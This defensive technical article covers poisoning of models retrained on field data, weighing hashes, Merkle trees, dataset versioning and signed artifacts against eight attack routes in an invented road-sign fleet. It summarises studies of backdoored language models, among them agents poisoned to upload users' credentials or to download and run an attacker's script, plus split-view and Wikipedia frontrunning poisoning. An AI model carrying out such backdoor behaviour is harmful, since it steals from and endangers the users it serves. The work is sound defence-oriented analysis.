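# Data provenance, lineage and signed artifacts as defences against poisoning in retrained models

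## How a model retrained on field data can be poisoned

Engineers train a machine-learning model by giving it many example inputs, usually with the right answers attached, and using an optimisation procedure to adjust its numerical parameters until its outputs match. After release, many products, such as speech recognisers and driver-assistance cameras, encounter cases that their makers never collected. The makers therefore gather field data, which is data from the deployed system's users, devices or sensors, and train the next version on it. The retraining pipeline is the sequence of collection, storage, labelling, training, testing and release that turns field data into a new model.

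When a model is retrained on field data, anyone who can influence that data can influence the next model. Poisoning means changing what a model learns by tampering with its training data, its training software or its parameters. One family of defences is meant to establish where everything in the pipeline came from. It includes provenance (the record of an artifact's origin and of the process that made it), lineage (the chain of links from a model back through its datasets to individual records) and digital signatures, with which the holder of a private key endorses particular content. How well these defences protect a model depends on how the attack enters the pipeline.

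### One week in a retraining pipeline

A hypothetical company makes a road-sign recogniser, a model that names the sign in a camera image. The current version runs in 20,000 vehicles. Every week the company trains a new version on 1,000,000 images from those vehicles, an average of 50 per vehicle.

When the sign recogniser has low confidence in a prediction, or the driver overrides it, the vehicle uploads the image to cloud storage with a vehicle identifier, the time and the prediction. A labelling contractor's staff label the sign type in most of the images. For the rest, the company uses corrections that drivers entered on the dashboard. Engineers then remove duplicates and unreadable images and freeze the rest as a snapshot, a fixed version of the dataset that they identify by a hash (a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes).

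Training starts from a base model, a general image-recognition network that the company downloaded from a public repository, and adjusts its parameters on the snapshot. Testers compare the new version with last week's on images they kept out of training. If the new version does at least as well, a release manager approves it and the company sends the file to all 20,000 vehicles. Those vehicles' doubtful cases become next week's uploads.

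Real pipelines work in much the same way. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe software that records a deployed system's inputs, outputs and user feedback, and routes all of it back into training. The feedback may be explicit, such as a rating, or indirect, such as how heavily a user edited an answer. They also point out that a change to a routing rule or a retry policy can alter what a dataset contains even if nobody has changed the data sources or the training code.

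### What an attacker may want

Attackers of such a pipeline have three broad aims. The first is general degradation, which makes the model worse overall, so that the recogniser misreads more signs of every kind. The second is a targeted error, which makes the model wrong on a chosen sort of ordinary input. For example, the recogniser might read 30 km/h signs of one older design as 80. The third is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the recogniser might handle stop signs correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it takes for speed limits.

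Ordinary testing is good at exposing general degradation because the average score drops. A targeted error barely changes the average if few test images show the affected sign. A backdoor may not change it at all, because the test set contains no images with the yellow stickers that trigger it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) documents this contrast in small classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Flipping labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoor poisoning succeeded on 96.7 to 100 per cent of triggered images, while accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points and accuracy on clothing fell by at most 3.3 points.

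Those results come from toy datasets, but language models behave the same way. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the unpoisoned one.

### Eight routes to the retrained model

A poisoning route is a way for an attacker to reach the retrained model, and the invented fleet has eight. A genuine source here means any user, device or labeller from which the company intends to accept data, even if that source is malicious.

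1. Malicious content from a genuine user or device. The owner of an enrolled vehicle puts yellow stickers on stop signs, drives past them and enters "speed limit 80" as the correction each time.
2. Records sent under a false or stolen identity. An attacker copies the upload credentials out of scrapped vehicles and sends in thousands of images from a laptop under their identifiers.
3. Alteration in transit or storage. An intruder with write access to the cloud store replaces several hundred images after the vehicles have uploaded them.
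4. False labels from an authorised labeller. A worker at the contractor takes a bribe to mark stickered stop signs as speed limits.
5. Substitution of a third-party dataset or base model. Someone uploads a backdoored network to the public repository under a name that the company's download script accepts.
6. Compromise of training code, dependencies or environment. A tampered release of an image-loading library paints yellow squares on a few hundred stop signs, and changes their labels, while the training run is in progress.
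7. Replacement of the model after training. An intruder swaps the tested model file on the release server for another one.
8. An insider who approves and signs poisoned material. The engineer in charge of the snapshot adds 500 poisoned images and signs the result with the company's own key.

The same yellow-sticker backdoor can arrive by any of these routes, and inspecting the finished model will not usually reveal which one was used. Some attacks also combine routes. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an insider who alters a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of a training run) and forces a restart, so that training resumes from the altered parameters. The guide also covers tampering with mixture weights, the proportions in which training draws on its various data sources. An attacker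 who raises the weight of a compromised source increases the effect of its poisoned records without adding any new ones. Both attacks belong under route 6, the compromise of the training environment, though an employee carries out the checkpoint attack.

Some of these routes are better confirmed in practice than others. Language models trained on text from the open web offer a near parallel to route 1, malicious content from a genuine source. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public discussion interfaces, where website visitors can post, are a feasible way to inject text at web scale. The paper also presents a method for estimating whether such text survives crawling and the developers' filtering, a step that earlier work had mostly skipped.

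Third-party models and software dependencies (routes 5 and 6) have already led to security incidents. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, through its own build pipeline, and the release stole cloud credentials. In their account, neither incident involved a model learning something false. But malicious code on a training machine can poison any model trained there, and so can an attacker with stolen credentials for the machine's storage.

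A hostile publisher can also train the backdoor into the base model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language-model agents (trained existing models further on a smaller dataset) to do the requested work but also upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. The larger of the two fine-tuned models averaged within 0.6 points of the original across 18 benchmarks, so a company that chose its base model by published scores would have had no warning.

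### How little poison is enough

A malicious driver controls one vehicle, or perhaps a few, out of 20,000. A growing fleet dilutes the attack if its success depends on the share of the training data that is bad, but not if it depends on the number of bad examples. In the second case, growth also makes the attacker harder to find.

Earlier work on language models generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to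 make the best use of computing power. The largest model was therefore trained on some 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest.

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the output (roughly, how improbable it is as text) with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 indicated visibly broken text.

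The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

Two further experiments separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share more directly. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success varied with the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. The other experiment used fine-tuning, the closest of these settings to the fleet's weekly run. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, comply with harmful requests that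 it would otherwise refuse. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

These findings have considerable limits. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small beside the leading commercial models. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the work, that attackers usually find it harder to get any chosen material into the training set than to get enough of it in. That is a fair point about web text, but it is much less reassuring for field data, because the pipeline exists to take in what drivers send.

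Later experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors, but the thresholds were higher. Pallakonda and colleagues independently varied the number of poisoned examples (25 to 3,181) and clean ones (795 to 3,181) across 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and different random seeds had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent. The amount of clean data did matter in one respect, because once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch.

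Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during initial training can survive clean later training. They poisoned only the initial corpus of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor was designed to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts.

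With a rare string as the trigger, the figure fell from 20 per cent at the full 0.1 per cent poisoning rate to 1.4 per cent with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had sufficed for gibberish. Each rate was tested in a single run, and because the corpus stayed the same size, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the result suggests that the figure of 250 documents applies to one easy behaviour rather than to poisoning in general.

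In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. They instilled a liking for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, by fine-tuning on terse answers to unrelated questions, with every reference to the subject filtered out. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. One possible explanation is that clean data counteracts a general leaning but cannot unteach the response to a secret trigger, because it contains nothing about the trigger. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

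*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how general degradation depends on the poisoned share of the training data, ε. It compared poisoned language models with matched clean ones and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was approximately C·ε^a, where C and a drift with model size and training time. If the training loss varied smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, a would be 2, because the parameters would shift in proportion to ε and a small shift would raise the loss in proportion to its square. Halving the share would then quarter the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which the paper attributes to rare, extreme examples in the data. An attacker who wants to ruin the recogniser's general performance would need far more vehicles than one who wants a backdoor.

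Five vehicles in the invented fleet contribute an average of 250 images a week, which is 0.025 per cent of a snapshot, and twenty contribute 1,000. The thresholds come from language models and are not predictions for a road-sign recogniser, but they are reason enough not to rely on dilution. They also mean that a filter should be judged by how many poisoned images it lets through. If 250 are enough and an attacker submits 5,000, a filter that removes 95 per cent of them still leaves 250.

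### Why a control has to match a route

The company eventually has to persuade someone, perhaps a regulator, that the next release is fit for the road. A common way to do this is with an assurance argument, which uses a structured set of claims, each supported by reasoning and evidence, to argue that a system has a stated property. The top claim might be that nobody has poisoned this week's recogniser. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the images in the snapshot are the ones the vehicles uploaded.

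A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, an enrolled driver may have staged the photographs. The narrower claim would still hold, because the images came from a vehicle and nobody altered them, but it would no longer be enough to support the top claim.

A control is therefore evidence only against the routes it affects. Suppose every vehicle signs its uploads. A valid signature is then evidence that an upload did not come from an impostor who lacks the vehicle's key (route 2) and was not altered on the way to the company (route 3). It is not evidence against poisoning by the driver with the stickers, because his car signs his images like anyone else's. A hash of the snapshot can expose later changes to the file, but not poison that was already there when the engineers computed the hash.

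Published lists of controls are often less specific than this. The Coalition for Secure AI guide counts data provenance among the most effective defences against poisoning. It treats "data poisoning" as a single threat, for which it prescribes provenance, access controls and integrity verification. That advice is sound against an intruder in the cloud store, but a malicious driver or a bribed labeller can get poisoned data into the snapshot with valid provenance records even when all three controls work as designed. The guide is more specific about models and code, prescribing cryptographic signatures against tampering with a model's parameters and two-person review against tampering with its source code. A second reviewer for the snapshot would also hinder the insider of route 8, provided that the reviewer looks at the images and is not part of the scheme.

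## Hashes and dataset versions as evidence of integrity

Content has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. For example, the company that makes the road-sign recogniser might claim that the million images it trained on are byte-for-byte identical to those its engineers froze on Friday evening. The claim means little without the stated time, and it leaves open whether the images were of good quality at that point.

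Official guidance sometimes uses "integrity" more loosely. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, takes its definition from a US intelligence lexicon. There, integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, lineage and conformance with business rules. The lexicon also gives a narrower sense for data being moved, which is that people can verify that nobody has changed it unexpectedly, and hashes are evidence of integrity only in this sense.

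### From one fingerprint to a tree

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel in an image gives an unrelated one.

Security depends on two further properties. First, nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches the hash of an existing one, so an intruder cannot replace an image and keep its hash. Second, nobody can feasibly create two different files with the same hash. The second property matters when the attacker supplies the original. Without it, a malicious driver could prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one that share a hash, upload the harmless one, and have an accomplice swap them in storage. MD5, an older hash function still in wide use, lost this property in 2004,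 when cryptographers published different files with the same MD5 hash.

The engineers could pack the whole snapshot into one archive and hash that. A mismatch would show that something had changed but not what, and adding one image would mean reading all million again. Hashing each image, or each chunk of a few thousand records, solves both problems but leaves a long list of hashes that also needs protection. A Merkle tree hashes these hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, identifies the whole dataset.

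In this example, a dataset has four records, each containing an image and its label. An intruder changes the label of record 3 from "stop" to "80 km/h". The fingerprints below are invented and only four characters long.

| Node | Computed from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | record 1, "stop" | a41c | a41c |
| L2 | record 2, "30 km/h" | 07de | 07de |
| L3 | record 3, "stop", later "80 km/h" | 9b52 | e310 |
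| L4 | record 4, "no entry" | 5f88 | 5f88 |
| P | L1 and L2 | c6a9 | c6a9 |
| Q | L3 and L4 | 1d74 | 82fb |
| Root | P and Q | 3e05 | b7c1 |

Anyone who kept the original root can tell that the dataset has changed. Someone who kept the whole tree can also find the change quickly. P still matches, so records 1 and 2 are intact, but Q does not, and below it only L3 differs. A tree over a million records has about 20 levels, so the search takes about 20 steps. Proving that one image belongs to the snapshot takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doesn't require sharing the other images.

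The tree covers only the data hashed into its leaves. If the company had hashed only the images and kept the labels in a separate database, the root would still have been 3e05 after the intruder's edit.

### Snapshots of a dataset that keeps growing

Field data arrives every day, so the company needs many snapshots and cannot store a full copy for each. Versioning tools solve this by borrowing from Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of source code. Each saved version in Git, called a commit, is a complete snapshot rather than a list of differences (GitHub, *Commits are snapshots, not diffs*, 2020).

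lakeFS, a tool for versioning data in cloud storage, builds a Merkle tree with two layers. It sorts the records by path, divides them into contiguous ranges, and computes

record ID = h( h(path) ‖ h(identity) )

range ID = h( record ID₁ + … + record IDₙ )

where h is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and the identity is a SHA-256 hash of the content or some other string unique to it. A top-level file called the meta-range lists all the ranges, and its own hash depends on all of theirs. If Tuesday's uploads affect only one range, lakeFS writes a new version of that range and a new meta-range, and reuses everything else. From the storage inventories of two partner companies, its developers estimate that someone who commits 20 times a day would reuse at least 99 per cent of the previous commit's blocks each time.

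DVC (Data Version Control) works with ordinary files. It hashes each file, lists the hashes of a directory's files, and hashes that list, according to DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*. DVC puts the data in a separate store, while Git holds only small text files containing the hashes. Those hashes are usually MD5, and in April 2024 DVC's description of its file format listed no other option. MD5 is adequate against accidental corruption and against an intruder who must match the hash of an honest file. It is a weak choice for field data, because a hostile driver may have made both the original file and a different one with the same hash.

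To tie a training run to a snapshot, the company has to record the commit ID or root hash. A branch name such as "main" is not enough, because a branch in lakeFS is a pointer that moves to different data with every commit. The company also has to record the hashes of the training code, the preprocessing code, the base model and the resulting model, along with the software versions and the settings, including the random seed and the mixture weights. DVC writes much of this into a lock file. An example in *dvc files*, a guide to its formats, lists the hash of the training script, a learning rate of 0.001, 100 epochs (passes through the data) and the hash of the finished model. DVC relies on the same inputs and command always giving the same output. Training on graphics processors often does not meet this condition, so a rerun that produces a different model is not in itself a sign of tampering.

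A recorded hash is useful only if someone recomputes it from the data that the training job is about to read. lakeFS keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and manages pointers to it. If an intruder bypasses lakeFS and overwrites an image in that storage, the commit ID stays the same, because lakeFS computed it from identities recorded earlier. DVC stores file timestamps so that it can skip hashing files that seem unchanged. In the DVC forum thread *How to identify data corruption?*, a user described a corrupted file in cloud storage that DVC's status commands had not flagged. One reply pointed to a setting that forces a check on every transfer, and another said that DVC normally checks anyway. The developer of git-annex, a similar tool, had postponed such checks because they are slow for big files. He later made them the default, partly for security, according to git-annex's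 *day 321 download verification*.

The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only database that the company verifies each time a training run opens it. If the check fails, the company should abort the run and audit the whole database.

### When the content changes after the list

Public image datasets are a good test of what hashing achieves, because for years most of them did not use it. Many are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes an index of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described an attack called split-view poisoning, in which users later receive a different image from the one the maintainer saw at the same address.

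An attacker can change what a dataset's web addresses return without breaking into anything, by buying domain names that lapsed when their owners stopped paying. Expired domains hosted 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51 per cent of those in COYO-700M, two widely used collections. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either one for 60 US dollars a year, which for LAION-400M means about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with 1,000 dollars could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it.

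To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered each with a "not found" error. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. A buyer of domains controls the images but not the captions, so they chose 1,000 images whose captions mentioned, for example, an apple, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. The aim was for a model trained on the result to label that picture an apple. The attack worked on 60 per cent of the ten targets they tried, and each required changing 0.00025 per cent of the dataset.

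To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer adds to the index a SHA-256 hash of every image as first seen, and the download software discards any image that does not match its hash. This works if the attack comes after the hashing and the index is genuine. The hashes must cover the images themselves. LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which left the images unprotected.

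Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 set of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving images. Websites resize, crop and re-encode images, and any of these changes the hash. The closest thing to a real attack that the team found in this dataset was one domain whose new owner served advertisements.

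COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same under small visual changes and so would keep more of the images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match that hash, so it offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

Those figures describe 2022 and 2023, and practice has since changed, though unevenly. After the team's warning, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. LAION-400M's maintainers made checking optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. In May 2025 the NSA guidance still called the attack a viable threat and asked maintainers to hash all raw data and periodically re-download it to check for changes.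 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, also lists expired domains among the risks. Neither document measured how many users now check the hashes.

### When the poison arrives before the hash

The second attack in the paper, frontrunning poisoning, adds malicious content just before the snapshot. Its example is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and whose volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes or hours. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and an edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverts it five minutes later. Every hash of the copy will match, because the hashes are computed after the malicious edit is already in it.

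The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given article. English Wikipedia made its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through articles in numerical order at a steady pace and publishing its progress. An attacker could work out how long after the start of the previous run an article was copied, then add that interval to the start time of the current run to predict when it would be copied again. Carlini and colleagues found that most of these predictions were accurate to within half an hour.

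They then estimated how often a well-timed edit would survive. For an edit made at offset *a* from the predicted time, the share of poisoned articles is

A(a) = average over articles of [ probability that nobody reverts the edit before the copy ] × [ 1 if the edit comes before the copy, 0 if it comes too late ]

A larger offset leaves volunteers less time to react but makes it more likely that the attacker misses the copy. With the best offset, an attacker could poison an estimated 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia documents. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The team calculated these figures from the edit history and made no malicious edits. The estimates don't account for the address bans and rate limits that would prevent vandalism on that scale, but an attacker who wants a few hundred poisoned documents needs far less than 6.5 per cent.

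Their timing defence has two versions, both of which force the attacker to keep malicious content in place for longer than moderators take to notice it. The first copies the articles in random order over a longer period. If moderators need 2.5 hours on average and the copying takes 24, a randomly timed edit has roughly a 10 per cent chance of being live when its article is copied. The second holds the finished copy back for a period, such as a day, and applies any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would have raised the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. The moderators have to be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to revert good edits.

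*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, likewise suggests randomising the order of collection. Neither version helps if the edit looks fine to a human reader or if nobody watches the article. The team told Wikipedia about the problem, but in 2025 the NSA guidance still described Wikipedia's copies as being made twice a month at known times.

On the wider web, there may be no moderator to remove a malicious comment. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If nobody removes the comment, the attacker doesn't need to post it just before a crawl, and the archived copy containing it will still match the archive's hash.

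### Choosing the moment for field data

The sign company stores its images itself, which gives it an advantage over the maintainers of public datasets. No outside website re-encodes the images, so strict hash checking rejects few harmless ones. The company still has to decide when to compute the hashes.

| Moment of hashing | Later changes that a check can expose | What the hash already includes |
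|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle, at capture | On the network, in cloud storage, in the training copy | Staged scenes, tampered camera software |
| On arrival in the cloud | In cloud storage, in the training copy | The above, plus changes on the network |
| At Friday's freeze | In the frozen snapshot and the training copy | The above, plus a week of changes in storage |

If the company hashes only on Friday, and an intruder replaces several hundred images on Wednesday, the snapshot will contain the replacements and still pass every check. Hashing each image at capture makes the replacement detectable, but it doesn't protect the label, which does not exist yet. The label needs its own hash when the labeller submits it. The hashes must also be stored where the intruder cannot write, since someone who can replace both an image and its hash will pass the check. Signatures are used to establish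 who vouches for a hash.

Hashing early does not protect against the driver with the yellow stickers, whose images are malicious from the start. The timing defence can help a little, because a weekly freeze is as predictable as Wikipedia's schedule. If the company's checks for suspicious uploads take two days, everything that arrives in the last two days before the freeze, about 286,000 of the million images, goes into training unchecked. A driver who knows the schedule can upload during that period. Holding each upload back until its checks have finished removes this advantage, but means the model is trained on slightly older data. Vehicle uploads don't have volunteer readers as Wikipedia does, so the delay is only as useful as the checks the company runs during it.

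Some changes to a snapshot are legitimate. Drivers ask the company to delete their images, reviewers correct labels, and engineers blur faces. Each of these changes the root, and staff will learn to ignore an alarm that goes off every week for innocent reasons. The company should therefore create a new snapshot for such changes, never edit an existing one, and account for every difference between the two. The NSA guidance recommends storing each altered item as a new entry with a note of the change, and having the person who made the change sign it.

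Keeping old dataset versions makes deletion requests harder to honour. Removing an image from the current version in lakeFS leaves it in earlier commits until a clean-up erases the stored file, so the company has to run the clean-up as well. It can keep the deleted record's hash to check the rest of the old hash tree, but it can no longer retrain on exactly the old data or roll back to it in full. If that hash covers only a vehicle identifier and a time, someone could recover both by hashing every plausible combination until one matched. Adding a random value to each record before hashing, and deleting that value along with the record, prevents this.

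A log of authorised changes lets the company distinguish most tampering from maintenance. Suppose that in one week it deletes 1,200 images on request and corrects the labels of 8,000 others. Comparing the old and new hash trees shows that 9,203 records differ. Of these, 9,200 match entries in the log, and the other three need investigating. If a bribed worker changed a label through the normal system, that change would also match the log, so this check would miss it.

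## Signatures on datasets and models as evidence of authenticity

A digital signature ties a dataset's hash to the holder of a particular private key, which makes it much harder for an intruder to replace the dataset and its recorded hash together. The signature is also evidence that the dataset is authentic, meaning that it comes from the party named as its source.

A signature is evidence of content's integrity and authenticity, but not of its truth. Content can have integrity without being authentic. If an impostor sends the sign company an image and the cloud server hashes it on arrival, the image may stay unchanged from then on, even though it never came from a vehicle. Authentic content can also be false, as when the driver with the yellow stickers labels a stop sign "speed limit 80" in an upload from his enrolled vehicle.

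### Keys, certificates and the public log

A signer generates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to hand out. Signing and verification then take this form, where h is the hash function:

signature = Sign( private key, h(content) )

Verify( public key, h(content), signature ) = accept or reject

If anyone changes the content, verification fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that the public key will verify.

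Anyone can generate a pair of keys. An intruder who signs a backdoored model with his own key produces a mathematically valid signature, so the verifier has to know whose public key it is using. The usual solution is a certificate, in which an organisation the verifier already trusts signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular party.

Many signers keep the same key for years. Anyone who copies such a key can sign poisoned models in the owner's name until the owner notices and withdraws it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a white paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes this risk and identifies short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, is the best-known source of these certificates.

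Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job would use Sigstore to sign a model. The job logs in through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons, and receives a certificate that ties a public key to the identity of the job or its developer. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a list that anyone can inspect. The job uploads proof of this entry along with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

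This leaves no long-lived key to steal. But an attacker who takes over the job's login can request a new certificate and sign anything, so the company has to protect the login as carefully as it would the key.

An insider with access could still release a model as if the company had signed it, although according to Sigstore the log is meant to prevent this. The release would leave a log entry that the company might notice. If the company releases a model every Monday, an entry on a Thursday night should prompt questions, provided someone is watching the log. The log is much less useful against an engineer who slips 500 poisoned images into the regular snapshot, because the resulting model produces one ordinary entry on the expected day.

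### Signing a model, step by step

A model release usually consists of several files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing them together, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI describe the procedure:

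1. The signing program hashes each file, for example with SHA-256. It can hash very large files in portions, in parallel.
2. It builds a manifest that pairs every file with its hash, and puts the manifest into a canonical form, so that the same files always produce the same bytes. The format for this is an in-toto statement, a standard way to record claims about software.
3. It signs the manifest and wraps manifest and signature together in an envelope. An outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the certificate or other material needed for verification. The result is a separate file beside the model, so no model format has to change.
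4. Before loading the model, the recipient's program checks the signature. With Sigstore, the recipient has to tell it which identity should have signed and which login provider should have vouched for that identity.
5. The program recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. It accepts the model only if they all match.

Suppose an intruder on the company's release server leaves the recogniser's parameters unchanged but edits the class list, the file that maps the model's numerical outputs to sign names. Output 14 now means "80 km/h" instead of "stop". The shortened hashes below are again invented.

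| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash recomputed in the vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 71c0 | 71c0 | Match |
| Class list | e48a | 19f3 | Mismatch |
| Camera settings | 5d26 | 5d26 | Match |

The vehicle rejects the whole release. The intruder cannot correct the manifest without invalidating the signature, and if he signs a new manifest with his own key, the identity check fails.

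Signing the files separately would be weaker, because the intruder could combine this week's parameters with last year's class list and each file would have a genuine signature. A single signed manifest prevents such mixtures, but the intruder could still substitute a complete older release, whose signature remains valid. The vehicle therefore has to check the version as well as the signature.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible. An insider could alter it between the end of training and publication, and a signature added only at publication would cover the altered version. CoSAI also recommends verifying the signature as late as possible, ideally just before a program loads the model into memory.

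### "As attested by identity A"

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A".

| Kind of claim | Example for the sign recogniser | How a recipient could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This release has root hash 8d17 | Hash the files again |
| Provenance | This release came from running training script T on snapshot 3e05 | Repeat the training, if it is reproducible |
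| General property | This release reads 98.7 per cent of test signs correctly | Repeat the test, given the same images |

A valid signature shows that someone signed the claim with A's key, but not that the claim is correct. For claims about provenance and general properties, most recipients will have to take A's word. CoSAI acknowledges this, and in its scheme recipients first decide which identities they trust, then check the signatures, and reduce their trust in anyone found to have made a false claim.

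A has to be honest and also able to know whether the statement is true. The engineer who freezes the snapshot can know its hash, but he cannot know whether a driver staged some of the photographs. If he signed the statement "this snapshot contains no poison", the signature would verify, but the statement would be very weak evidence that the snapshot is clean. Reducing trust in A afterwards is also a weak remedy for a backdoor, because the false claim may not come to light until someone has used the trigger on the road.

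The white paper says that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, since these depend on the training process and the data. Some of its other claims are less careful, such as the claim that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when something fails. A signature proves that the company released exactly this model, so if the model were faulty, the signature would seem to help a claimant as much as the company.

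CoSAI also sets out three maturity levels. At the first, an organisation signs each model as a single opaque object, which establishes who made it and that nobody has changed it. At the second, it links the signatures of a model and its dependencies, so that a recipient can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model. At the third, it signs structured statements about the model's development and properties, and software enforces rules based on them, such as rejecting any model trained on an unapproved dataset. Recipients can check more claims at the higher levels, but they still have to trust whoever signed them.

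### How far signing has spread

NVIDIA, which helped to define OMS, is the clearest case of adoption. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in the company's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. NVIDIA says each signature covers the parameters, configuration files and related assets of one model version as a unit.

The status of OMS on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says its authors integrated OMS into Kaggle, but then calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In that design, Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. The uploader has no extra work to do, but the signature cannot reveal changes made to the model between training and upload, and anyone who steals an account can get models signed under its identity.

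Later announcements claim more than the evidence supports. In November 2025, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) declared that the question was no longer whether to adopt model signing but how quickly. Research from August 2026, discussed below, still describes the signing of complete releases as rare on open model hubs. Even a count of signed models would not show how many users are protected, because a signature protects only those who verify it.

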